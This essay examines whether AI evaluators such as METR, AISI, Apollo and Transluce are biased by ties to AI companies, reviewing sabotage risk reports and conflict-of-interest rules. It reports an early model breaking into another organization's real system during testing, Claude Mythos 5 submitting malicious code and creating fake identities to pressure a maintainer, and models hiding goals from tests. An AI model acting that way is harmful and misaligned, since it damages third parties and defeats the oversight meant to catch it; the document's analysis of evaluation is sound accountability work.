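METR's first review assessed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Holden Karnofsky, who had once advised METR, was one of the report's four main authors. METR classed its disagreements with the report as minor, significant or critical, where a critical one would probably change the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review had 23 disagreements, including six significant ones. The published version had 12, of which three were significant and none was critical.

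The list may have shrunk by nearly half because METR became less critical or because Anthropic fixed its report. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the points, which is plausible, but readers can't check because METR didn't publish the earlier draft.

METR did better in March 2026, when it published two reviews, one for each version of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. The first contains 23 disagreements, eight of them significant. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant disagreements and six minor ones, and an appendix gives the text of each. METR recommends reading the first review, which is harsher (METR, 2026).

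Some points in METR's review would be surprising from a reviewer trying to please Anthropic. Anthropic had written that none of 16 surveyed staff members thought Opus 4.6 could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers after someone followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

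Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its own experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out hidden tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to think that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected problems too.

METR would not endorse one of Anthropic's four key claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It marked its agreement as "uncertain", partly because models can often tell that a test is artificial.

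METR also dropped three of its original objections and downgraded a fourth because of what Anthropic told it in private. For one of the three, METR says Anthropic explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research, but METR doesn't disclose the explanation, so readers have to trust its judgment that the explanation was good.

The review METR (2026) published in May is the harshest of the five. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR replied that the staff survey behind this claim was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key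 field.

METR also objected that Anthropic had ignored the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR found roughly this happening at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's case relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR did not examine whether the company was right to withhold it.

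Jurkovic and colleagues call the October review "relatively lightweight" because they saw only the internal version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report's misalignment section presents its argument as eight numbered claims and includes Claude's review of that argument. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarized METR's position, writing that it questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

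### The incident nobody had noticed

In its March review, METR admitted that its confidence rested partly on Opus 4.6 having already been public for weeks without a major incident. METR didn't know, and apparently neither did Anthropic, that an early version of the model had broken into another organization's real computer system in January.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company discovered the January break-in. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which included the January break-in. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

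METR's remark was accurate as written, because the break-in happened during a test before the model's release, but the model's record was worse than METR thought. METR's main objection in March, that Anthropic's tests might be missing bad behavior, turned out to be correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

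A conclusion that turns out to be too reassuring isn't necessarily a sign of bias. A reviewer with no friends at Anthropic would probably have missed the break-in too, unless they had asked for the raw transcripts, because Anthropic itself apparently hadn't noticed it. The episode also suggests that an evaluator can help a company learn about its own problems by asking for the files, even before the evaluator writes anything.

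### A factor of almost two

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it had plausibly passed two overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

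The public wording was literally true, but it suggested a comfortable gap where there was hardly any. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR publicly disputed Anthropic's statement about its own safety policy while METR staff had desks in Anthropic's offices, and less than two weeks before Anthropic's shares started trading. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that METR's ties haven't silenced it. Anthropic also deserves some credit, since it could have redacted the private wording and evidently didn't.

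The wider assessment relied partly on a score that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for models from all developers was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

METR's expectations don't seem to have produced this result. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup. Ajeya Cotra went further than her METR colleagues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from their public text that Anthropic had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. That threshold requires progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly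 because of AI. She had not seen the unredacted version. On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

Readers can't check how METR got from the benchmark scores to its overall judgment, because it had to leave out evidence that included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Mowshowitz thought the access was worth the redactions, but wants Congress to demand the full report. News coverage mostly can't convey this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributes the claim of a doubling to "an independent monitoring group", but METR's critics dispute that it is independent.

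### What METR admits it left out

These reviews contain criticism, but METR admitted in its own account of its report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the project. That need was the reason for the silent exit and the high bar for objecting to redactions. METR also avoided comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

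METR's report opens by stating that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions. But METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without notice in the text. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing from them, though none of them had a right to approve the report.

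Some of these choices are milder than they sound, since any careful writer cuts claims that are both shaky and beside the point. But METR held back *unflattering* claims of this kind and doesn't indicate that it was equally strict with flattering ones. A report that drops weak criticism and keeps weak praise can be too favorable overall even if every sentence in it is true.

The decision not to compare companies probably harms the public most. Suppose three of the four companies monitored nearly everything their AI agents did, and the fourth monitored a tenth of it. A report that described the companies only as a group would make the fourth look better than it was and the others look worse. Letting a company leave without public notice has a similar effect, because the company with the most to hide has the most reason to leave.

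METR stands by its conclusions and has called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. It also described the project as "not designed to provide robust accountability". That statement and a similar admission about the Hugging Face investigation are the only direct evidence in the record that any tie changed what an evaluator published. The tie was METR's need for access as an organization, which would remain even if every tester sold their shares and moved to another city. METR has not reported that friendships, past jobs or donors affected a report, but it would find those effects much harder to notice.

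The problem did not go away when access improved. In November METR noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped it partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion, so METR has no finding on a question that many people would like answered.

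### The UK institute and Claude Mythos 5

AISI is a government body, so it doesn't have to raise money from donors, but two of its top technical staff came from AI companies. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with the model's safeguards off and internet access deliberately switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI disclosed the incident on August 4 and found no evidence of real-world harm.

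AISI published the incident even though it was embarrassing for Anthropic. At the end of August, Anthropic accepted that the incident reflected problems with the alignment of its models as well as with security.

But AISI had an interest of its own, because it had set up the test that went wrong. If the model attacked only because it thought everything was a simulation, much of the blame would fall on whoever had let it onto the live internet. An outside body would be a better judge of that than either AISI or Anthropic. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review by METR, but METR seems to have closer ties to Anthropic than AISI does.

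The case is weak evidence on whether former company staff are lenient toward the companies. The institute's best-known alumni came from Anthropic's competitors, so loyalty to an old employer would, if anything, have made them harsher toward Anthropic.

### Why these reports can't settle the question

METR's record looks quite good for an evaluator with so many ties. It has accused Anthropic of miscounting a survey and disputed the company's public statement about its own speed. A sincere critic could still argue that METR disputes the details and then endorses the main conclusions, which a lenient evaluator would also do if it wanted to seem tough.

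No evaluator without ties to the companies has reviewed the same private evidence, so nobody knows what one would have written. Such an evaluator might have found many more than METR's 23 disagreements about Opus 4.6, or it might have found far fewer and missed the problem with the survey.

The companies also choose who assesses them. A company might pick METR because it expects a sympathetic reading. It is equally possible that only companies confident in their safeguards invite outside evaluators, in which case even an unbiased evaluator would keep concluding that the risk was low. Either kind of selection would produce the pattern in the table.

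Later events are also weak evidence of whether METR's judgments were right. No catastrophe has followed from any of the models it judged to be low-risk. But if the true chance of one had been 2% for each of the five reviews, which is far too high to call "very low", there would still have been a 90% chance that nothing happened.

Finally, a finding that an evaluator softens before the first draft leaves no trace, even when METR publishes two versions of a review.

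### How to test for bias

Someone could learn much more by asking other people to review the same evidence. The organizers would give two groups of assessors the file from a finished assessment, such as the private material on Claude Opus 4 from 2025, which may now be old enough for Anthropic to share. One group would have ties to the company, such as a past job or close friends there, and the other would have no ties but similar results on a work test. None of the assessors would know what METR had concluded, and each would list disagreements and rate them on METR's scale of minor, significant and critical.

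Comparing the two groups would not be enough, because they might differ in skill or in how alarmed they are about AI. The organizers could deal with this by changing the company's name and other identifying details in half the files, chosen at random. A tie to Anthropic can affect a judgment only if the assessor thinks the file is about Anthropic. They could also plant some flaws, agreeing beforehand that each was serious. With 20 planted flaws, the average results might look like this:

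| Assessors | Company's name | Flaws found | Flaws graded significant or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ties | Real | 16 | 6 |
| With ties | Changed | 16 | 11 |
| Without ties | Real | 12 | 8 |
| Without ties | Changed | 12 | 8 |

In this invented case, the assessors with ties are better at finding flaws, but they excuse five of them when they know whose flaws they are. The public would learn of more serious problems from the assessors without ties, though they are less skilled. If the first two rows had both shown 11, the ties would have done no visible harm, and the assessors with ties would be the better choice. Planting a few harmless oddities in the same files would reveal which assessors treat everything as a danger.

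The field may be too small for the simplest version of this study. Suppose the number of disagreements people list has a standard deviation of four, and ties reduce it by two on average. The organizers would need about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and METR had 35 staff in August. They would need far fewer if each person with ties reviewed two similar files, one with the real name and one with a changed name, and they compared each person's two reviews. If the difference between a person's two counts had a standard deviation of 2.5, about 15 people would be enough.

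Even a well-run study would probably understate the bias, because assessors in an experiment don't risk upsetting a friend, losing a job offer or ending their employer's access. Some would also recognize Anthropic's writing style regardless of the name on the file.

A smaller study could look directly for the softening that METR has admitted to. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies before it wrote the public one. Under a confidentiality agreement, an outside researcher could mark every claim in the private reports as flattering or unflattering and as strongly or weakly supported, then check which ones METR published. If the public report included 70% of the weakly supported flattering claims but only 30% of the equally weak unflattering ones, that would suggest METR had softened it. The researcher would also have to separate the claims that METR cut from those that the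 companies redacted. The study would miss anything left out of the private reports, but it would need only one new reader and no new assessors, and METR and the four companies could agree to it now.

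## Disclosure and recusal rules at evaluation organizations

Nobody has run such a study, so readers' main protection against biased testers is the evaluators' own rules. These rely on disclosure (telling readers about a conflict of interest) and recusal (keeping the person with the conflict out of the assessment). METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have each published a policy, and the AI Evaluator Forum has tried to set a common minimum with AEF-1.

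### METR's outsider test

METR's policy uses the same outsider test that Bak-Coleman cites against METR. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on a risk assessment, and what each person contributed. They then consider whether publishing all of this would materially reduce a reasonable outsider's trust. METR commits to mitigating the conflicts it can and disclosing the rest.

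The test's advantage is that it covers conflicts a list could miss. METR has to consider anything that could reduce an outsider's trust, such as a brother's shares in the company, an old quarrel with a manager there or a former mentor on its staff, even if nobody thought of it when writing the policy. Staff also record what each person did, so METR can treat someone who kept the servers running differently from someone who graded transcripts.

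Its weakness is that METR's staff have to guess what an outsider would think, and they may guess badly. Someone in Berkeley who has friends at every AI company could easily see nothing unusual in having a housemate at Anthropic, while an accountant in Ohio might be shocked. METR could find out in an afternoon by showing anonymized descriptions of conflicts to a dozen people from other professions and asking how much each conflict would reduce their trust.

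The test also covers only the staff who work on an assessment, so METR deals with donors through a separate ban on gifts from AI companies and their current employees.

### Fixed rules at Apollo Research and Transluce

Apollo Research published four rules in November 2025, as part of a longer internal policy. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organization under evaluation, and it turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

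Apollo generally charges companies a market price for its evaluations, while METR takes no fees. The rule on pay stops a company from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but Apollo could still want another contract. The recusal rule is strict about shares, but the published version doesn't specify who decides what counts as a financial interest, or whether a few thousand dollars in an index fund would qualify.

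Apollo's grant from the Frontier Model Forum is a borderline case under the rule on grants. The grant may comply with the rule's wording because the forum is a separate organization from its member companies, but the money still comes from an industry body.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, is the most detailed of the three. Anyone who carries out or oversees an evaluation meant to provide public accountability must report potential conflicts, and Transluce then either recuses them or gives their work extra scrutiny. At a minimum, it recuses people who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse, a "spousal equivalent" or a dependent. The policy does not define "significant". It covers board members and supervised contractors as well as employees.

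Transluce also publishes funding figures that most evaluators don't. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves. As of November, it had never done a paid evaluation, though its policy allows them.

Transluce, which evaluates AI models, received 38% of its revenue from staff of two companies that build them. METR would have had to refuse all of that money. If Transluce published a harsh report on Anthropic, nobody at the company could order the donors to stop giving, but they might stop anyway, and the money would be hard to replace. The true share from AI wealth could be higher, because Transluce counts only donors who were employees when they gave, so a gift from a former employee with $20 million in shares would not appear in the figure.

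Transluce deserves credit for publishing numbers that look this bad. Readers can't make the same kind of calculation for METR, because its donor list gives no amounts.

### Who wrote AEF-1 and what it requires

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, and the AEF-1 standard dates to December 4, 2025. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the group's public launch in San Diego, Transluce promised the release of a new standard at the event. The standard's lead author is Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance. Evaluators therefore wrote their own standard. This is common in young professions, but it gives the drafters a reason to avoid rules that their own organizations would fail to meet.

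Most of AEF-1 concerns whether an evaluator can do the job properly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these conditions. The evaluator needs at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and enough time to be thorough, and it must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

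Part 2 of the standard contains the conflict rules. Section 2.2 bars the company under assessment from having organizational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict of interest policy and follow it. Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose clearly any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. For example, it must disclose any equity that a competitor of the assessed company holds in the evaluator, and whether its evaluation staff also work for the assessed company or a direct competitor. A checklist at the back restates these requirements as questions.

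The AI Evaluator Forum names three early adopters of AEF-1. Transluce used it for its mental health evaluation, METR used it for the *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio refers to it in its principles. Adoption is voluntary, and evaluators fill in the checklist themselves. Kalkar and colleagues think agreement is growing on the conditions evaluators need, but that there is little discussion of the institutions that would make sure those conditions are met.

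### Researcher R under each policy

The table applies the four sets of rules to researcher R's ties to company A. The last two rows concern R's employer.

| Tie | METR | Apollo | Transluce | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million in A's shares | Mitigation, or disclosure if METR can't mitigate | Recusal | Recusal | Disclosure |
| Left A nine months ago | Judged case by case | Not mentioned | Judged case by case | General duty to disclose, no specific question |
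| Housemate works at A | Judged case by case | Not mentioned | Judged case by case | General duty to disclose, no specific question |
| Job approach from A | Judged case by case | Unclear | Judged case by case | General duty to disclose, no specific question |
| Donor to the evaluator owns shares in A | Outside the outsider test | Not mentioned | Disclosed if the donor worked for A or a close rival when giving | No specific question |
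| A's rival funds or partly owns the evaluator | Funding barred | Barred outside evaluation contracts if Apollo also tests the rival | Funding allowed but disclosed | Stake allowed but disclosed |

Apollo and Transluce would keep R off the assessment because of the shares alone. If R sold them, Apollo's published rules would probably let R take part, unless Apollo counts a possible salary as a financial interest. Transluce and METR would have to use their judgment about the other three ties. An evaluator with no policy beyond the minimum in AEF-1 could put R in charge despite all four ties, as long as it disclosed them.

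The published recusal rules also don't clearly stop R from assessing company A's main rival. Apollo's rule covers a financial interest in the organization under evaluation, and Transluce's minimum covers a developer's own systems. Someone with a $5 million stake in A could therefore grade the models that compete with A's. The money at stake for R would usually be small, but an evaluator that recuses R from assessing A may well assign R to the rival, because R is then available and knows the industry.

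### Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1

In a critique of AEF-1 published on December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman complains that the document is about 19 pages long while medical journal editors use about one. He also complains that nearly all of its 39 references are about AI and around a third are to the drafters' own work. The comparison of lengths is unfair, since much of AEF-1 is about access and methods. The complaint about references is more serious, because medicine has decades of experience with industry money and the drafters apparently made little use of that experience.

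Bak-Coleman's main criticism is that the employment question does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. He is right about the question, but section 2.4 also generally requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, and a job offer from the company under assessment is one. An evaluator that hid an offer would violate AEF-1 even if it answered every question on the checklist truthfully. This is consistent with his criticism, since he claims only that no *specific prompt* would catch such ties.

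The missing question still matters because people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. The general duty has worked unevenly at METR. It disclosed one team member's job talks with Anthropic, but its *Frontier Risk Report* checklist left out Tom Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. One more question about jobs held in the past few years and any current job talks would have covered both.

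Bak-Coleman also points out that section 2.2 bars control only by the company under assessment, so a rival could in principle control the evaluator. This is a strange omission, since a rival has an obvious reason to want a damaging report. The disclosure rule on competitors' equity reduces the problem because readers would at least learn of the stake, but it would not necessarily reveal control through a contract or a large grant.

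Among ties to family and friends, AEF-1 appears to specifically address only the closest financial ones, such as direct equity held by a spouse or dependent. Bak-Coleman's rag doll gives his shares to his sister before he starts evaluating the company, and no question on the checklist would reveal this. The general duty could again cover such ties, but it works less well here because reasonable people disagree about whether a friend from graduate school is a conflict, whereas almost everyone would agree that a job offer is one. A workable question might cover anyone the tester lives with, is closely related to or sees socially every week.

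He objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, especially if it receives money through a pooled fund. AEF-1 could require it to ask about such stakes when a donor provides more than a certain share of its budget. With a 5% threshold, METR would not have had to ask Jaan Tallinn, whose 2025 grant was less than 1% of METR's new commitments. A lower threshold would cover him but also create a lot of paperwork about donors whose gifts could have little influence.

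His remaining criticism is that AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. No conflict policy could do much about this, because nearly every evaluator has that hope and disclosing it wouldn't help readers tell one report from another. Adan and colleagues treat the problem as one of infrastructure. By their definition, evaluators are independent only if they can also run and repeat their tests and sustain their work over time. They therefore say an evaluator controls a philanthropic grant while it lasts but only partly controls free credits, because the provider can withdraw them. By this standard, METR would only partly control its free model access.

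People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after his first critique, in November, and pointed him to AEF-1 as an answer. Neither the Forum nor METR appears to have replied publicly to his second critique by December 5, two days after it was published.

### What the open letter adds

The Forum's open letter of September 2026 addresses some of these problems, but it covers only embedded evaluators and is not binding. It calls on frontier companies to rely on evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs. This is broader than section 2.2 because it also excludes control by a rival. A minority investment, like Anthropic's in Goodfire, would probably still be acceptable.

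The letter also rules out any payment "or other reward" that depends on the findings. A job promised in return for a favorable report would break this rule, but ordinary job discussions would not, because the job doesn't depend on the findings.

The letter's most useful addition may be protection against retaliation. It calls for safeguards against lawsuits and for funding that continues even if an evaluator reaches unflattering conclusions. These protections address the fear of losing money much better than disclosure does. The letter is less clear about the fear of losing access, since a company could honor every condition for one assessment and choose a different evaluator for the next.

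Other conditions would make biased reports easier to detect. Companies should embed several evaluators and encourage them to publish their disagreements with each other and with company staff. Evaluators should also be able to speak promptly to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. If METR and Accenture disagreed in public about the same safeguard, readers would have reason to look more closely at both, whatever either had disclosed.

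The letter does not specifically cover individual testers' shares, former employers or housemates. These fall under a general condition that evaluators disclose and mitigate conflicts, so researcher R's case would depend on each evaluator's own policy.

### How far back journals look

Scientific journals use different periods for declaring recent ties. The period is 48 months at *PNAS*. The standard form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers 36 months for most financial relationships and has no time limit for support for the work itself. In the *Nature* journals, authors instead declare recent, present or "anticipated" employment by an organization that could gain or lose from the paper, where "recent" means during the research project.

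R left company A nine months ago. The medical editors' form would require R to declare the job for another 27 months, and the *PNAS* rule for another 39 months. The *Nature* wording might not cover the old job if the assessment began after R left, but it could cover a job that R expected to take. AEF-1 could cover both past and future jobs in about two lines by combining a fixed period with a question about expected employment.

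A disclosure period of three or four years can be justified even in a field where models go out of date within months, because disclosure doesn't stop anyone from working and the loyalty it is meant to reveal doesn't end when a company releases a new model. The main drawback is that so many testers might have something to declare that readers stop paying attention.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

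Experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got advice from another participant who had examined the jar up close. Some advisers also earned more if the guess was accurate, but others had a conflict of interest because they earned more if it was too high. Only some of the guessers were told about this conflict.

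| Adviser's pay | Guesser told about it? | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards accurate guesses | Yes | about $16 | about $14 |
| Rewards high guesses | No | about $20 | about $17 |
| Rewards high guesses | Yes | about $24 | about $18 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised their biased advice by about $4, but the guessers discounted it by only about $3 more. The advisers earned more than when the conflict was secret, and the guessers earned less.

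Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice. They may also feel free to exaggerate because those people have had fair warning. The second explanation seems more relevant to AI testing. A METR tester is unlikely to inflate a finding to offset readers' skepticism, but a team that has written frankly about its conflicts could easily feel that it has dealt with them.

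Advisers in a laboratory experiment also have little to lose, because they deal with a stranger once, anonymously, for a few dollars. A tester who exaggerates puts their career at risk, and METR publishes enough reports for people to notice a pattern. The experiment is therefore good evidence that disclosure doesn't reliably remove bias, but much weaker evidence that METR's disclosures have made its reports worse.

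Readers of an AI assessment are in some ways worse off than the guessers, who had at least glimpsed the jar and knew that the advice was too high. In its November report on Anthropic, METR includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and notes that some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they hide. A reader who learns that one team member was in job talks can't tell whether to raise, lower or keep the estimate of "about twice as fast".

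Charnock and colleagues are more positive about disclosure, arguing that it makes sources of bias more visible and easier to manage. They recommend that the agreement between a developer and an embedded evaluator cover conflicts of interest from the start. Early disclosure does seem to help managers, who can still reassign a tester or add a reviewer. Disclosure helps readers less, because they learn of the conflict after the work is over.

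Disclosure may do the most good when it persuades people to get rid of the conflict. In a 2014 study, *Nothing to Declare*, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and they gave better advice. A tester can sell listed shares or turn down a job approach. If an evaluation organization announced at the start of an assessment that it would publish every tester's holdings, a tester might sell those shares without being ordered to. The effect would be much weaker for a past job, which a tester can't undo.

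### Recusal on a small staff

Recusal avoids these problems, but it can leave a small evaluator with too few people. Suppose an evaluator has 25 testers, six of whom can judge whether a training run looks normal. Two of the six used to work at company A, and two others are spending the autumn at company B. If the evaluator recuses the former employees, it has only two people left for an assessment of A that involves training records. If one of them resigned or was approached by A about a job, the evaluator might not be able to do the assessment well.

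Recusing people from an assessment also doesn't remove their influence on it. R might have designed the tasks that colleagues run on A's model, or trained the person who grades them. A formal recusal should therefore cover conversations about the assessment as well as work on it. Embedding makes recusal easier to enforce, since most of the evidence stays on the company's equipment. Recusal is harder for a founder or manager, who may decide the testers' pay and promotion without reading any transcripts.

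If a whole organization has a conflict of interest, a conflicted employee can't hand the work to a colleague. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from checking Anthropic because of its staff's social ties and its shared workspace at Constellation. METR could move offices fairly easily, but it couldn't recuse itself over its staff's whole network of friendships without giving up its main work. Giving the job to another evaluator would help only if that evaluator's staff had fewer friends at Anthropic.

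Partial recusal is often better for a small organization than a complete ban. A staff member with ties to the developer could spend two days before the assessment listing which of the developer's logs to request, which systems tend to fail and which engineers know about them. The staff member would then have no access to the evidence and no part in grading it or writing the report. The list could still steer colleagues away from something, so the organization should ask a tester with no ties to the developer what is missing from it.

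## Ethics rules for staff of government AI institutes

Testers at the government institutes work under conflict-of-interest rules that lawmakers wrote for public employees in general, mostly long before AI models were tested. These rules are stricter about financial interests than METR's or Apollo's published policies, and breaking the main one is a crime in the United States. They cover friendships much less thoroughly, and the American rules deliberately do not cover beliefs.

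### Shares and the criminal law

CAISI, which the government recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff are federal employees. A federal criminal law that Congress passed in 1962, 18 U.S.C. § 208, forbids them to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their own finances. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a willful violation. Giving advice and investigating both count as taking part, so the ban could apply to a tester who graded transcripts but made no decisions.

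The financial interests of an employee's spouse or minor child count as the employee's own. So do those of any organization the employee works for and any company they are negotiating with about a job.

The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) explains when the ban applies. The matter has to focus on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable group of them, such as a regulation that applies only to meat packers. A safety rule for every employer is too broad. The effect on the employee's finances can be of any size, but it must be direct and predictable. An effect that depends on speculative later events doesn't count.

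Researcher R, who owns $5 million in company A's shares, might cite that last point to justify working on A at CAISI, since a CAISI test doesn't decide whether A may sell its model and might not move the share price. But a finding that the model could help someone build a weapon could easily delay its release. An ethics official would probably reject R's argument, and R would be taking a big risk by relying on it without asking one first.

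The 2009 edition of the rules exempts small holdings. An employee and their immediate family can together own up to $15,000 in listed securities of the companies directly involved in a matter. The limit rises to $25,000 when companies affected only indirectly are included. For example, an adviser reviewing a new cancer drug could own $20,000 of stock in the maker of the only competing drug, but not $30,000. American law can therefore stop a tester with a large stake in one developer from testing a rival's model, which Apollo's and Transluce's published recusal rules don't clearly do.

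Holdings in diversified funds are exempt whatever their size. Holdings in funds that concentrate on one industry are exempt only up to $50,000, so an employee with more than that in an AI fund could have a conflict of interest.

The exemption for small shareholdings works badly for people from AI companies. It covers only publicly traded securities, so before Anthropic's listing in November 2026 it wouldn't have covered even $1,000 of Anthropic stock. The definition of a security doesn't mention stock options, which many former employees hold. A rise in the share price can also push a holding over the $15,000 limit. A tester with 150 Anthropic shares would have been under the limit at the November 20 closing price of $88.30, but the shares would be worth $16,725 if the price returned to its first-day opening of $111.50. The tester would then have to stop work on Anthropic, sell some shares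 or get a waiver.

### Selling the shares or getting a waiver

Selling the shares ends the financial conflict, and an agency can order a sale if the conflict with an employee's duties is substantial. An employee who has to sell may be able to defer the tax by getting a certificate from the Office of Government Ethics before the sale. If nearly all of R's $5 million were profit, a certificate could defer about $1.2 million in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8%. A private evaluator such as METR can't offer this deferral. In August 2025 the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance on certificates for property that people sell privately, which could matter to recruits with unlisted shares.

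The certificate wouldn't help R if a lock-up still prevented the sale. R could work on other things in the meantime or ask for a waiver. To grant one, a senior official would have to determine in writing, before R started, that the interest was not substantial enough to be likely to affect R's work. It is hard to see how an official could honestly conclude that about a stake worth 20 years of a tester's pay.

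Section 209 of the same law bars outside employers from paying or topping up a federal employee's salary. Company A couldn't, for instance, make up the difference between R's old pay and a government salary. Section 209 does allow R to stay in A's ordinary pension or stock bonus plan, although an interest in A's stock could still bar R from working on A's models under section 208.

### Former employers, housemates and best friends

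R would still have other ties to A after selling the shares. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), employees should stay out of a matter that directly involves a former employer for a year after leaving if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. R left A nine months ago, so R would normally have to wait another three months before testing A's models.

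The agency can shorten the wait if it decides that its need for the person outweighs the damage to public trust. It can consider how much discretion the job involves and how hard the work would be to reassign. In one of the rule's examples, a new employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission probably couldn't join an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage they had just left, but might be allowed to review one of its routine filings. Similarly, CAISI might let R check whether A's model runs properly on CAISI's test software, but not decide whether A's safeguards are good enough.

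This flexibility is useful to a small organization. ABC News reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. CAISI probably has few people who could replace a recused specialist. But it doesn't have to put such an authorization in writing unless the employee asks, so outsiders may never learn how often it makes exceptions.

A company could also try to buy goodwill by giving a departing employee an unusually generous payment. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers* disqualifies the recipient from matters involving that company for two years after the payment. If A made an exception to its normal pay arrangements and let R keep $1 million in unvested shares because R was joining CAISI, R would probably face this longer ban.

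Living with a housemate who works at A could keep R off A's models for even longer. The impartiality rule covers matters that affect the finances of anyone in an employee's household, and the housemate probably owns shares in A. The rule doesn't define "household", so an ethics official might have to decide whether housemates belong to the same one. If they do, the restriction lasts as long as R and the housemate live together, unless the agency makes an exception.

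Friends who live elsewhere aren't on the list, but one of the rule's examples resembles AI testing. A Defense Department employee leads the office that tests a new jet engine, and their lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it and is responsible for presenting it to the government. The employee could reasonably conclude that they should step aside. In another example, an employee who tests aircraft electronics has an adult child in the manufacturer's human resources division. That employee could reasonably carry on, because the child's job has nothing to do with the product.

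The difference between these cases is useful for AI institutes because it depends on what the friend or relative does. A tester whose best friend runs A's monitoring system shouldn't assess that system, but a cousin in A's marketing department is probably harmless. However, employees are mostly left to raise friendships themselves, and someone who sees nothing odd about a friendship may never mention it. Supervisors have more freedom, because a note in the Code of Federal Regulations allows them to reassign work over concerns about appearances that the impartiality rule doesn't cover.

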